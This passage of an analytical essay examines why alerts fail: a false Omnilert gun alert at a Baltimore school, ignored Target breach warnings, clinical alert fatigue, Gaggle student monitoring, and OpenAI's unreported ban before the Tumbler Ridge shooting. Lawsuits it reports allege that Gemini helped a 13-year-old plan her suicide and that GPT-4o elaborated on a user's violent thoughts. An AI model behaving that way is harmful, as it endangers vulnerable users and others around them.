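The description also changed along the way. Omnilert sent an image for review, but by the time patrol officers received the alert, it had become a report of a person with a weapon, which sounds as though somebody had seen one. According to the complaint, officers at the scene blamed the "stupid AI cameras", so at least some of them knew or guessed where the report had come from. But they didn't know that three people had already looked at the image and rejected it.

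That news was available inside their own department. A police representative had helped cancel the alert, and ten people in the department had received it. Other officers from the department arrived seventeen minutes after the cancellation, by the district's times. Responsibility gaps usually seem to lie between organisations, but this one lay within a single police department, where some staff knew there was no gun and others acted as though there were.

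For these last handovers, *Omnilert Litigation*, by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, recommends logging cancellations automatically in the dispatch system, having dispatchers verify an alert's status before they send officers, and telling those officers when a call began with an AI alert. It also recommends requiring designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. Such a rule would need an exception for a person who sees a gun firsthand, since someone could bring one into the school after an alert is cancelled.

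### Who could have prevented what

Two failures led to the handcuffs, one in detection and one in communication. First, the software flagged a harmless object, and Omnilert's reviewers passed the alert on. Only Omnilert could have prevented this that night, with better software, a higher threshold or stricter reviewers. Second, the cancellation did not reach the people who went on to act. Omnilert could have made it harder to miss. The district could have shortened the list of recipients and made sure that principals knew whom to call. The principal could have waited until she reached the safety office, and the police could have checked with their own facilitator.

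Each failure was necessary for the harm. Without the detection error there would have been nothing to cancel, and if the cancellation had got through, the error would have taken up two minutes of three people's time. But fixing the detection error has a bigger downside. If Omnilert raises its threshold, its system will also miss more real guns, and an injured student in Nashville is already suing the company over a gun the system allegedly failed to detect. Making a cancellation more visible involves no such trade-off, provided that the people who cancel alerts are usually right, as those who cancelled the Kenwood alert were.

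GovTech's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy* reports that three days after the incident, the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program "did what it was supposed to do" by alerting administrators and safety officers, who then worked to verify the alert. It also reports Omnilert's position that the alert was a false positive but that the system had responded as designed. That is a fair description of the two minutes up to 7:06. Omnilert designed the product to send doubtful images to people, and the right people reviewed the image and rejected the alert.

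That is a poor defence of the following seventeen minutes, because the cancellation message and the way the image opened on a phone were also part of the system. When the students sued, Omnilert added that everyone who received the alert had also received notice of the cancellation. This is consistent with the inspector general's account, in which the message arrived but the principal didn't see it. A vendor that knows its customers will open alerts on their phones can test whether they notice a cancellation while zoomed in on the image.

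The district said that it and the police would make sure staff "fully understand and follow established protocols". Public Justice (2025), an advocacy group, contrasts the safety office, which followed protocol by not calling the police, with the principal, who acted independently. The contrast is accurate, and it places nearly all the fault on the principal. Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fits in part. The principal was a minor recipient of the alert, the screen she saw was confusing, and nobody can now prove that she had attended the training. But she had more control than Elish's operators usually have, because she was not struggling to control a machine in an emergency and, by her own account, she knew there were safety staff she could ask.

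### *Allen v. Omnilert*

Allen and his three friends sued on 17 November 2026 in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. The defendants are Omnilert, Baltimore County, the county's Board of Education, and individual school and police officials. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The students accuse the police of an unlawful stop and search, and school officials of failing to adopt adequate procedures to keep false alerts from bringing armed officers. Their claims include false arrest, false imprisonment, and unreasonable search and seizure. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses officials of having "unleashed this technology on their own students" without any protocols against false alerts. The complaint also notes that Omnilert had patented the system barely a year before the district installed it.

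The allegation about protocols is too strong if taken literally, because the district had a procedure for false alerts and its safety staff followed it. But the district seems to have lacked a reliable way to ensure that people acted on a cancellation once others had seen the picture. The inspector general's findings support the students on this point. Matthews reports that investigators found weaknesses in school procedures that let cancelled alerts reach the police as possible active threats.

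The students accuse Omnilert of negligence in providing its gun-detection services. They allege that its human reviewers missed the error and forwarded the alert. The district had bought that review as a service and set aside $560,000 a year for it, or about $5 per student. Omnilert can reply that its reviewers are meant to forward anything doubtful, and that the customer's staff corrected the mistake long before the police set out. The design of the cancellation notice may be harder for the company to defend, since it is relevant to what happened after the correction.

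The students want compensatory damages, which cover their losses, and punitive damages, which punish the defendant. They also want a court order barring the county and its schools from using Gun Detect, or anything comparable, until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The order would not bind the vendor, Omnilert, which could keep selling the same notification screen to other districts. Omnilert says more than 600 schools have used its technology.

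Omnilert at first declined to comment on the suit, then issued an apology saying that what the students went through "should not have happened". It defended sending anything that might be a firearm to trained people, saying that missing a real gun is "the worst possible outcome", and cited the quick cancellation as evidence that human review matters. The district and the police declined to comment on pending litigation. Freya Jamison, a lawyer for the students, said that the principal had not publicly apologized to them or their families.

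## Deciding whether to act on an alert

At Kenwood, the principal acted on an alert that safety staff had already cancelled. The opposite failure happens when a correct alert reaches the right organisation and nobody there acts on it. The people who receive alerts often have understandable reasons to hold back, even if this can look like laziness. Most of the alerts they see may be false. It may be nobody's job to answer them, or the person whose job it is may be asleep. Acting may be expensive, and the recipient may doubt that the decision is hers to make.

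### The Target breach

In late 2013, thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target, even though its security software had raised several alerts about the intrusion. Security tools have changed a great deal since then, but few cases of ignored alerts are as well documented publicly.

The thieves entered Target's network on 12 November with a login they had stolen from a refrigeration contractor. By the end of the month they had infected most of the company's tills with a program that copied card details as customers paid. They then installed a second program on a Target server to send the copies out of the network. A $1.6 million detection tool from the security company FireEye flagged the second program. The table is based on the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which the committee's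 majority staff compiled from press reports and expert analyses.

| Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 28 November | Target's Symantec antivirus software detects malicious activity on the same server |
| 30 November | The thieves install the program that moves the data, and FireEye's tool raises its first urgent alerts |
| 2–3 December | The thieves update the program twice, setting off more alerts, and begin sending data out |
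| 12 December | The US Justice Department tells Target about the breach |
| 15 December | Target removes most of the malware |
| 19 December | Target tells the public |

Target therefore had about two days between FireEye's first alerts and the first transfer of data. *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (Schneier, 2014) quotes Bloomberg Businessweek's finding that the alarms came early enough to prevent the theft.

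Businessweek's investigation, as summarised by the Star Tribune, also found that the alerts reached Target's monitoring team in Bangalore, which passed the warning on to the security centre in Minneapolis, and that no action followed. According to MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014), the tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but two people who audited its performance afterwards said that Target's security team had switched that function off. The security chief of another FireEye customer told Businessweek that this was not unusual, because security teams want to make the last decision themselves, but that switching the function off puts pressure on them to find and clean infected computers quickly.

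It is still unclear why nobody in Minneapolis acted on FireEye's alert. The Senate staff pointed out that the alert had the generic name "malware.binary" and suggested that employees might have taken it for a false alarm if the system produced alerts often. This was a guess, since the staff had no figures for how often it did.

The banks that had issued the stolen cards sued Target and gave a different explanation. Their *Memorandum of Law in Support of Financial Institution Plaintiffs’ Motion* (2015), which draws on sworn testimony from Target employees, argues that Target never connected FireEye's tool to the application that delivered its security alerts, so nobody was monitoring them. That would mean the alerts were not routed to the people who needed to see them, whereas in Businessweek's account people in Minneapolis knew about the danger and did not act. Neither account is conclusive,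 because the banks had a reason to make Target look careless and most of Businessweek's sources were anonymous.

A former security manager testified that several teams at Target shared responsibility for responding to a breach but had trouble communicating, and that the company had no formal process for following up possible threats. In April 2013 the consultancy Deloitte had told Target that it lacked "focused roles and responsibilities" for handling advanced threats. On 25 November an employee in the security centre emailed that an alert about unauthorised activity on the tills "looked kinda suspicious to me". The banks found no sign that anyone acted on the email.

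The time of year made it expensive for Target to act. On 26 November, when its antivirus software again detected a program that steals passwords, Target decided to "hold off" on a necessary change to avoid disrupting Cyber Monday, one of the busiest online shopping days of the year. The banks say the delay lasted until at least 13 December. Target also restricted changes to its computer systems throughout its highest-earning season.

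A company can compare the cost of acting with the harm it might prevent. If $p$ is the chance that an alert is real, $B$ the loss that acting would prevent if it is, and $C$ the cost of acting, then acting is worthwhile when

$$pB > C$$

BGR's *It Turns Out Target Could Have Easily Prevented Its Massive Security Breach* reports that Target had spent over $61 million on the breach by 1 February 2014 and faced more than 90 lawsuits. If only one in a hundred such alerts were real, and a prompt response to that one would have saved the whole $61 million, it would have been worth spending up to $610,000 on each alert. Having an analyst examine one server costs far less, although closing the tills on Cyber Monday might have cost more. A high rate of false alarms therefore justifies starting with an inexpensive check, but not ignoring the alert.

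The calculation looks different to the person making the decision, because anyone who interrupted sales in the busiest week of the year would have had to explain it that afternoon, while much of the loss from waiting fell on others. These included the banks that replaced the cards and refunded fraudulent purchases, and up to 70 million customers whose contact details the thieves also took.

In *In re Target Corporation Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2014), Target asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota to dismiss the banks' claims, arguing that it had no duty to protect them from criminals. Minnesota law generally imposes no such duty unless the two sides have a special relationship. The court allowed the negligence claim to proceed because a company must also take reasonable care when its own conduct creates a foreseeable risk. The banks had plausibly alleged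 that Target created such a risk by "disabling certain security features and failing to heed the warning signs". The court also found it plausible that only Target could have protected the data.

The ruling is weaker authority on ignored alerts than it first appears. The court said the allegation about switching off a security feature was enough on its own to support a direct negligence claim, but it did not say the same about ignoring a warning. It also had to assume that the banks' allegations were true. Target settled with the banks in December 2015 for about $39 million, so no court decided whether it had been negligent.

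### When most alerts are false or useless

Much of the evidence on alert overload comes from hospitals, because doctors and nurses have worked with automated warnings for decades. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

Overriding an alert is sometimes the right decision. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) reports that clinicians overrode 53% of about 157,000 alerts. Reviewers examined a sample of these overrides and judged about half of them appropriate. If the sample was typical, clinicians wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all the alerts.

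The number of alerts seems to matter as well as their quality. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians and found that they became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. If that rate held for five extra reminders, acceptance would fall to about a sixth of its original level. A vendor that adds a marginally useful alert may therefore make people ignore more useful ones, including those from other vendors.

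The best-known AI example is a model from the medical records company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Epic has since revised the model, so these figures describe an earlier version.

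Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that many of the Epic model's high scores came after doctors had already started to suspect sepsis. When the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the model did little better than chance. Better accuracy alone would not solve this problem, because a correct alert can still give the doctor no new information. Someone who receives many such alerts has good reason to stop reading them.

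Other sepsis tools have had more encouraging results. *Prospective, Multi-site Study of Patient Outcomes* (Adams et al., 2022) examined a system called TREWS in five hospitals. Among patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before treatment, the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The study was not randomised, and clinicians may have confirmed alerts sooner for patients who were easier to help.

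*Impact of a Deep Learning Sepsis Prediction Model on Quality of Care and Survival* (Boussina et al., 2024) compared two San Diego emergency departments before and after they introduced a different tool. The sepsis death rate fell by 1.9 percentage points. Other changes over the same period could explain part of the fall, but the hospital, apparently unlike Target, also sent each alert to someone who was on duty and knew the case was hers, the patient's nurse.

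### When several people receive the same alert

Sending an alert to more people may not make a response more likely. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané tested a similar idea in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They put each of 52 students alone in a room to discuss college life with others over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One speaker, who had earlier mentioned being prone to seizures, began to choke and ask for help. Darley and Latané varied how many other people each student believed were listening, and timed how long the student took to get help.

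| Who the student thought could hear | Sought help before the seizure ended | Sought help at all | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the student | 85% | 100% | 52 seconds |
| The student and one other | 62% | 85% | 93 seconds |
| The student and four others | 31% | 62% | 166 seconds |

Darley and Latané called this *diffusion of responsibility*. Each student felt less obliged to act because others could have acted instead. The students who stayed put still cared about the victim. Many had trembling hands, and when the experimenter came in they asked whether the victim was all right.

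If five real bystanders had each independently had a 31% chance of seeking help in time, the chance that at least one would do so would have been $1-0.69^5$, or about 84%. For two bystanders at 62% each it would have been 86%, and for one it was 85%. On these figures, four extra bystanders would have made almost no difference to the victim's chance of getting help. A company that copies an alert to five people instead of one may gain just as little, and Kenwood's experience suggests that doing so also puts more people in a position to act on an alert after someone has cancelled it.

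People in public places often behave better than the students did. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot et al., 2020) examined security camera footage of 219 street conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and the victim was more likely to get help when more people were present. But bystanders in a street can see whether anyone has stepped in. Someone reading an emailed alert at home is more like the student in the room, since she knows that others received it but not what they have done. Software could remove some of this uncertainty by showing every recipient who has taken charge of an alert.

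### School monitoring after hours

Schools that monitor students' online activity have a particular staffing problem because children use school accounts at night and at weekends. Gaggle, one of the main vendors in the United States, covers about six million students in roughly 1,500 school districts. *Beyond the Classroom* (Cai, 2026) describes Gaggle's three categories of flagged material: "violations", "questionable content" and "possible student situations". The last category covers imminent threats, such as suicide or violence, and prompts immediate contact with the school.

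*'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation for the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, describes how Gaggle handles alerts. Its software scans what students write and search for, then sends a screenshot of anything worrying to a human reviewer. If the reviewer thinks it may be serious, Gaggle alerts the school. When danger seems imminent, Gaggle calls school officials, and if nobody answers, it may ask the police to check on the child.

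Mrs Hale's vendor did not do this, and a similar rule might have spared her a night without treatment. But when the people who know a child don't answer the phone, the fallback sends police to the child's home on the basis of a screenshot. The reviewers may have looked at that screenshot only briefly. Cai cites critics who say that Gaggle expects low-paid contractors to process hundreds of incidents an hour. At 200 an hour, they would have 18 seconds for each.

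Police involvement can have serious consequences even when it is meant to help. In Polk County, Florida, officers told the school board that the school safety programme had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, leading to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts (Fortune, 2025). The figures don't show how many of those children needed to be in hospital, or how many cases began because nobody at the school answered.

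Bryan and Lurye focused on the public schools in Vancouver, Washington. Between October 2023 and October 2024, nearly 2,200 students there, about 10% of enrolment, were the subject of at least one alert. At the district's arts school, about one in four students were. The software flagged more than 1,000 documents for suicide and almost 800 for threats of violence. Many of these alerts were serious, but others were false alarms, including an essay about the importance of consent and a short story with a mildly violent scene.

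Despite those totals, one Vancouver counsellor reported receiving only three or four alerts a month, far fewer than a hospital doctor receives. The district contacted parents immediately in about half the cases. Some staff valued even the false alarms. Another counsellor said they gave her a reason to meet students she didn't know. In the Highline district, near Seattle, staff feared that traffickers were exploiting one student. The student typed messages for Gaggle to pick up, knowing that a member of staff would read them.

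Such successes depend on having someone to respond. Vancouver's latest contract with Gaggle cost $328,036 for three school years, roughly the cost of one extra counsellor. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote a 2023 RAND study of school monitoring, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts would not prevent more suicides in schools that have too few counsellors. His study found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks. Education Week (2021), however, reported Gaggle's claim that it had saved 1,408 lives in a single year, a figure based on reports from schools, flagged content containing a clear suicide plan, or both. Counting a flagged plan as a saved life assumes that someone responded and that the response worked.

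Schools in Owasso, Oklahoma, received almost 1,000 Gaggle alerts in the 2023–24 school year, including 168 for harassment. A student there died by suicide in 2024 after relentless bullying, and a federal investigation later found that the district had shown "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. This suggests that a lack of warnings was not the district's main problem, but it doesn't prove that staff ignored Gaggle alerts, because those reports came from families.

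Gaggle's design also has to balance speed against privacy. Vancouver officials accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, because anyone with the links could open Gaggle's screenshots without a password. The company now requires a login after 72 hours, but leaves the links open until then so that staff who receive an alert on their phones late at night can respond quickly. Three days is a long time to leave a child's private writing unprotected, but a staff member who forgets a password at midnight could respond too late to save a life. Durham, North Carolina, decided in 2023 that exposing students' private lives was not worth it and stopped using the service.

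Recipients can also lack the evidence they need to judge an alert. In Lawrence, Kansas, students have sued over the school district's use of Gaggle. According to FindLaw, the software flagged dozens of students' artworks as indecent, and the school summoned the students. Administrators could not open the images, which had disappeared from the students' accounts, so the school had the authority to discipline the students but could not check whether they had done anything wrong. Administrators looked at copies that students had kept elsewhere only after months of requests.

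### *Emma v. Google*

In November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in a California court. Their complaint, which calls her Emma, alleges that Google's Gemini AI helped her plan her suicide and funeral over several months. Her school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT on its laptops, but she could still use AI Mode, a chatbot built into Google's search engine. She survived, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

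Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026) recounts the complaint's version of events. In February, Emma started a Google document titled "Funeral". By March, she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with the AI. On 17 March, about a month after she started the document, the school's monitoring software flagged it and sent a crisis alert. Her mother, who was away from home, logged into Emma's school account and saw her writing a suicide note, and her father then intervened. According to the complaint, "At no time did Google's products issue an alert of any kind."

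If the complaint is accurate, Google had far more information than the monitoring vendor, because it ran the model, the search engine and the document editor, and held months of conversation. The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) reports that Google told the news agency AFP it was reviewing the claims, and that Google argues AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm. If those safeguards detected the danger but responded only within the chat, the warning would have reached only the student, who was trying to hide it. The family also alleges that Google suppresses the records of students' conversations, so that schools and parents cannot read them.

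The school could do little about this itself. Administrators can switch Gemini on or off for different year groups, but they have complained that Google gave them no way to disable AI Mode, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026). Google announced new default settings for schools that month, but an executive said the company still offered no way to remove AI from search altogether.

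The alert that did go out may have reached the family only by luck. The Times and AFP both say that the school warned the parents. But in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), the family's lawyers say the warning came from a counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier and was still receiving its alerts because someone had misconfigured the software. The accounts may describe the same message, if reporters treated the former counsellor as speaking for the school, or the school may have sent a separate warning.

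It is unclear from the lawyers' page whether any current staff member received the alert that evening. If someone did, the outdated address merely added a recipient, but if no one did, a child's safety depended on a former counsellor who had no duty to read the message and could reasonably have deleted it. The family has sued neither the school nor the monitoring vendor, but both might now have to explain why the former counsellor was still on the list if she had ignored the alert.

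## Telling the police about a dangerous user

A counsellor who gets an alert about a student can usually find and talk to her, but a chatbot company that thinks a user may shoot someone has nobody to send. It can refuse to answer, ban the user or tell the police, and a ban does nothing to make the person less dangerous. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, without telling the police, and eight months later she killed eight people.

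### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI's automated systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for what one of the later lawsuits calls "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI's vice-president of global policy described what happened next in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. The company closed the account but did not refer her. Van Rootselaar then used a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching returning banned users, but it found this account only after the shooting, when her name became public.

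On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school and killed five students, a teacher and herself. About two dozen other people were injured, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. The public learned of the earlier ban about ten days later, from reports such as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Canadian ministers met the company on 24 February and were disappointed by its lack of "concrete changes", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. In the letter of 26 February, O'Leary promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of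 the thresholds at which the software flags violence. In late April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

The first lawsuit came on 9 March. The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026) reports that the parents of Maya Gebala, who was shot three times and has a catastrophic brain injury, sued OpenAI in the British Columbia Supreme Court. They alleged that the company had "specific knowledge" that the shooter was using ChatGPT to plan a mass attack.

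Seven more suits followed on 29 April in federal court in San Francisco, one of them on Gebala's behalf. According to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), the plaintiffs claim both that OpenAI should have told the police and that its GPT-4o model was a defective product, built to accept and elaborate on violent thoughts instead of challenging them. A referral to the police in June 2025 would have addressed only the first claim.

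On 2 September, students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed 30 more suits in the same court. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying the company had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province had been preparing its own case since at least July, when it hired law firms in Canada and the United States (Hitchins, *Government to pursue legal options against OpenAI, retains counsel*, 2026). The province sued OpenAI in a California federal court on 21 September.

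### Who decided not to call the police?

Everyone agrees that OpenAI flagged the account, that people reviewed it, and that the company chose to ban it rather than report it to the police. The dispute is about what the reviewers advised and why the company made that choice.

| Question | OpenAI's account | The plaintiffs' allegations |
|---|---|---|
| How serious did the chats look? | They showed no "credible and imminent planning" | Investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police |
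| Who made the decision? | Not Chris Lehane, the global affairs chief; the investigators do not report to him | Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval |
| Did public relations affect it? | No | Yes, executives put the company's image ahead of public safety |
| What about the second account? | The company learned of it after the shooting | The company failed to act when she opened it |

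The Wall Street Journal first reported the internal debate over calling the police, so the claim that some employees wanted to do so doesn't rest on the lawsuits alone. According to The Next Web's (2026) summary, about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, and some saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and recommended contacting Canadian police. Company leaders applied what a spokesperson later called a "higher threshold" and decided against it. The plaintiffs go further, claiming that the safety team as a whole recommended a referral, but the reporting supports their central point that people who had read the chats wanted to act on them.

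Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to the September suits by telling NPR that it was "absolutely false" to say that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that political or public relations factors played any part. In his published remarks, he doesn't say whether some reviewers recommended a referral or who made the final decision, although the remarks suggest that it was someone in his part of the company.

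The plaintiffs need Lehane's involvement mostly to show a motive. If he wasn't involved, leaders may still have overruled reviewers for a defensible reason, such as sincerely believing that the chats fell short of the company's standard. Outsiders would have to read the chats to judge that. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI has refused to show them to the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI told Ottawa in February that it was cooperating with the police investigation, so the police may have material that the province lacks.

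The police also knew things that OpenAI didn't. After the shooting, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) said that officers had visited the family's home several times over concerns about Van Rootselaar's mental health. They had also once seized guns from the home and later returned them to the lawful owner. Nobody could compare this history with the conversations in OpenAI's records.

An officer who already had a file on Van Rootselaar would have had more reason to take the chats seriously than one without a file, and could have checked whether there were guns in the house. But the police had already intervened more than once without preventing the attack. Eby has said that OpenAI had the opportunity to notify the authorities and potentially prevent the tragedy. The evidence shows only that a referral might have prevented it.

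### The threshold then and now

In June 2025, OpenAI required "credible and imminent planning" before it would refer a user to the police. According to O'Leary's letter, the company loosened its criteria several months before February 2026, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before the April lawsuits, says that the company now notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack.

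Replacing "planning" with "risk" changes what reviewers look for. A reviewer looking for a plan can check for a target, a method and a time. A person can be dangerous without typing any of these into a chatbot, especially if she plans elsewhere. Under the old wording, a reviewer who found no plan had good reason to stop there.

The word "imminent" is harder to understand. O'Leary wrote that under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to police if it discovered the account today. But the attack came eight months after the ban. Perhaps the chats pointed to an earlier attack that never happened. Otherwise OpenAI must now be reading "imminent" loosely, and users and police can learn little from the published rule about when OpenAI will refer an account.

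Before a case reaches the police, software flags a conversation and trained reviewers read it in context, including the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss it, ban the user or escalate it. Investigators then assess the few cases that suggest serious real-world harm, using structured criteria and advice from behavioural experts. Users can appeal a ban, but the policy describes no way to appeal a referral to the police.

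An earlier OpenAI post, covered in Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*, said only that reviewers *can* report someone who poses an imminent threat to others. The April version says that OpenAI does notify the police in such cases. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised the April version for not mentioning Tumbler Ridge.

Other large companies publish broader rules. Under its policy on government requests, Google may give an agency information, but does not commit to doing so, if it reasonably believes this can prevent a death or serious physical harm, such as in a school shooting. Meta states in its rules on violent content that it works with law enforcement when it believes there is a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. Neither company wrote its rule specifically for chatbots, where people may type violent thoughts they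 would never post in public.

OpenAI has also added an alternative to calling the police. Since July 2026, it has alerted parents when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence, provided the parent and teenager have linked their accounts (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). A parent can lock up a gun or call a doctor without an armed officer coming to the door. Van Rootselaar was 17 or 18 when OpenAI banned her, so such an alert might have reached her mother, but only if they had linked their accounts.

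### What happens after a referral

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out how little else the company disclosed. It did not say which countries were involved, how many referrals led to arrests, or whether 200 was more than in earlier quarters. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but without a count of mistaken referrals, outsiders cannot tell how often it reports harmless people to the police. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 but has not promised to include these figures.

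IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report, describes one case in which OpenAI reported a user. In March, a 25-year-old Florida man began telling ChatGPT about a break-up, and his messages soon turned into threats to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, and in May federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office.

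Deputies checked on the woman and learned that the user had been harassing her by phone, text and social media. She had kept screenshots. They arrested him, and in August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking. He got eight years' probation, with no prison time and no formal conviction. The police could check the chats against her account, which made the referral much more useful than the chats alone would have been.

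The other case is less clear. OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who was accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. OpenAI's report may have saved the child's life, or it may have put a man in custody over messages that posed no real threat.

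In both cases, the police received the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The Brazilian lawyer objects to this, and he has a point. The same violent sentence can mean different things depending on whether the chatbot had just suggested a crime story, tried to calm the user down or encouraged him. The replies could also be evidence against OpenAI, since the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT made a user's violent thinking worse. Leaving them out saves the police some reading, but it also protects the company, whether or not that is the intent.

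The Brazilian report also had to go through two national agencies before it reached anyone who could visit the farmer. The direct contact that OpenAI promised Canada should shorten that route, but it won't help an officer who has to interpret an unfamiliar user's chats at night. At Kenwood High School, the police department sent armed officers in response to an alert it had already helped cancel.

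### Arguments over a legal duty

US and Canadian law allow companies to warn the police in an emergency. The US Stored Communications Act lets the companies it covers disclose a customer's communications to the government if they believe in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Canada's federal privacy law has a similar exception for emergencies that threaten someone's life, health or security. So if OpenAI had judged the danger urgent, privacy law probably wouldn't have prevented it from calling the RCMP. Whether negligence law requires a company to warn someone is a separate question.

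In February, Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened new legislation unless OpenAI quickly changed its approach. In late May, Giansante wrote in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* that Canada still had no clear legal framework requiring AI companies to alert the authorities. US states have so far concentrated on users who may harm themselves. California and New York require operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for responding to suicidal users, including referring them to crisis services. Those laws do not require a company to call the police about a user who threatens somebody else.

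Giansante argues for a duty to report by comparing AI companies with banks, which must report transactions linked to money laundering or terrorism, and with health professionals, who must report when a patient poses a serious threat. OpenAI set its own threshold for reporting, applied it in private and faced no legal penalty for setting it too high. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, also wants mandatory reporting. He told NPR that only those who profit from the technology examine the companies' safety systems.

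The comparison with banks is useful but incomplete, because a mistaken report of a violent threat does much more harm to the person reported. A bank's report usually leads to a review of financial records, while a report of a possible shooter may lead to officers arriving with guns, as at Kenwood, or to an involuntary hospital stay, as some Gaggle alerts did in Florida. It therefore makes sense to require stronger evidence for reporting a violent threat.

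A duty would also encourage companies to report too much, because they would be fined for missing a killer but not for reporting a harmless user, such as a novelist. Suppose one in every hundred people OpenAI now refers would otherwise have attacked someone. Its 200 referrals would include two attackers and 198 others. If a new law made the company refer ten times as many people and this caught one more attacker, the referrals would include three attackers and 1,997 others. Some people would accept that to prevent a school shooting, but legislators should know the rough numbers before voting for it. In March, Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Solomon had asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year. His request could have helped to provide those numbers.

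Some critics object to the principle as well as the mistakes. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* quotes Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, who asks how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, sees the lawsuits as an attempt to regulate speech. He told NPR that the cause of an atrocity is often unclear, and he worries that strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to the people who need them most.

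Goldman's worry is partly testable, because therapists have faced a similar rule for decades. Some US states require therapists to act when a patient threatens an identifiable person, while others only allow it. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates across states as they adopted these laws, and estimated that mandatory laws increased homicides by about 5%. One possible explanation is that patients with violent thoughts avoid treatment or stop talking about them. The estimate seems large for a rule that affects only people who see a therapist, so relying on it heavily would be unwise. Still, it shows that a duty to report must be judged by any violence it causes as well as the attacks it prevents.

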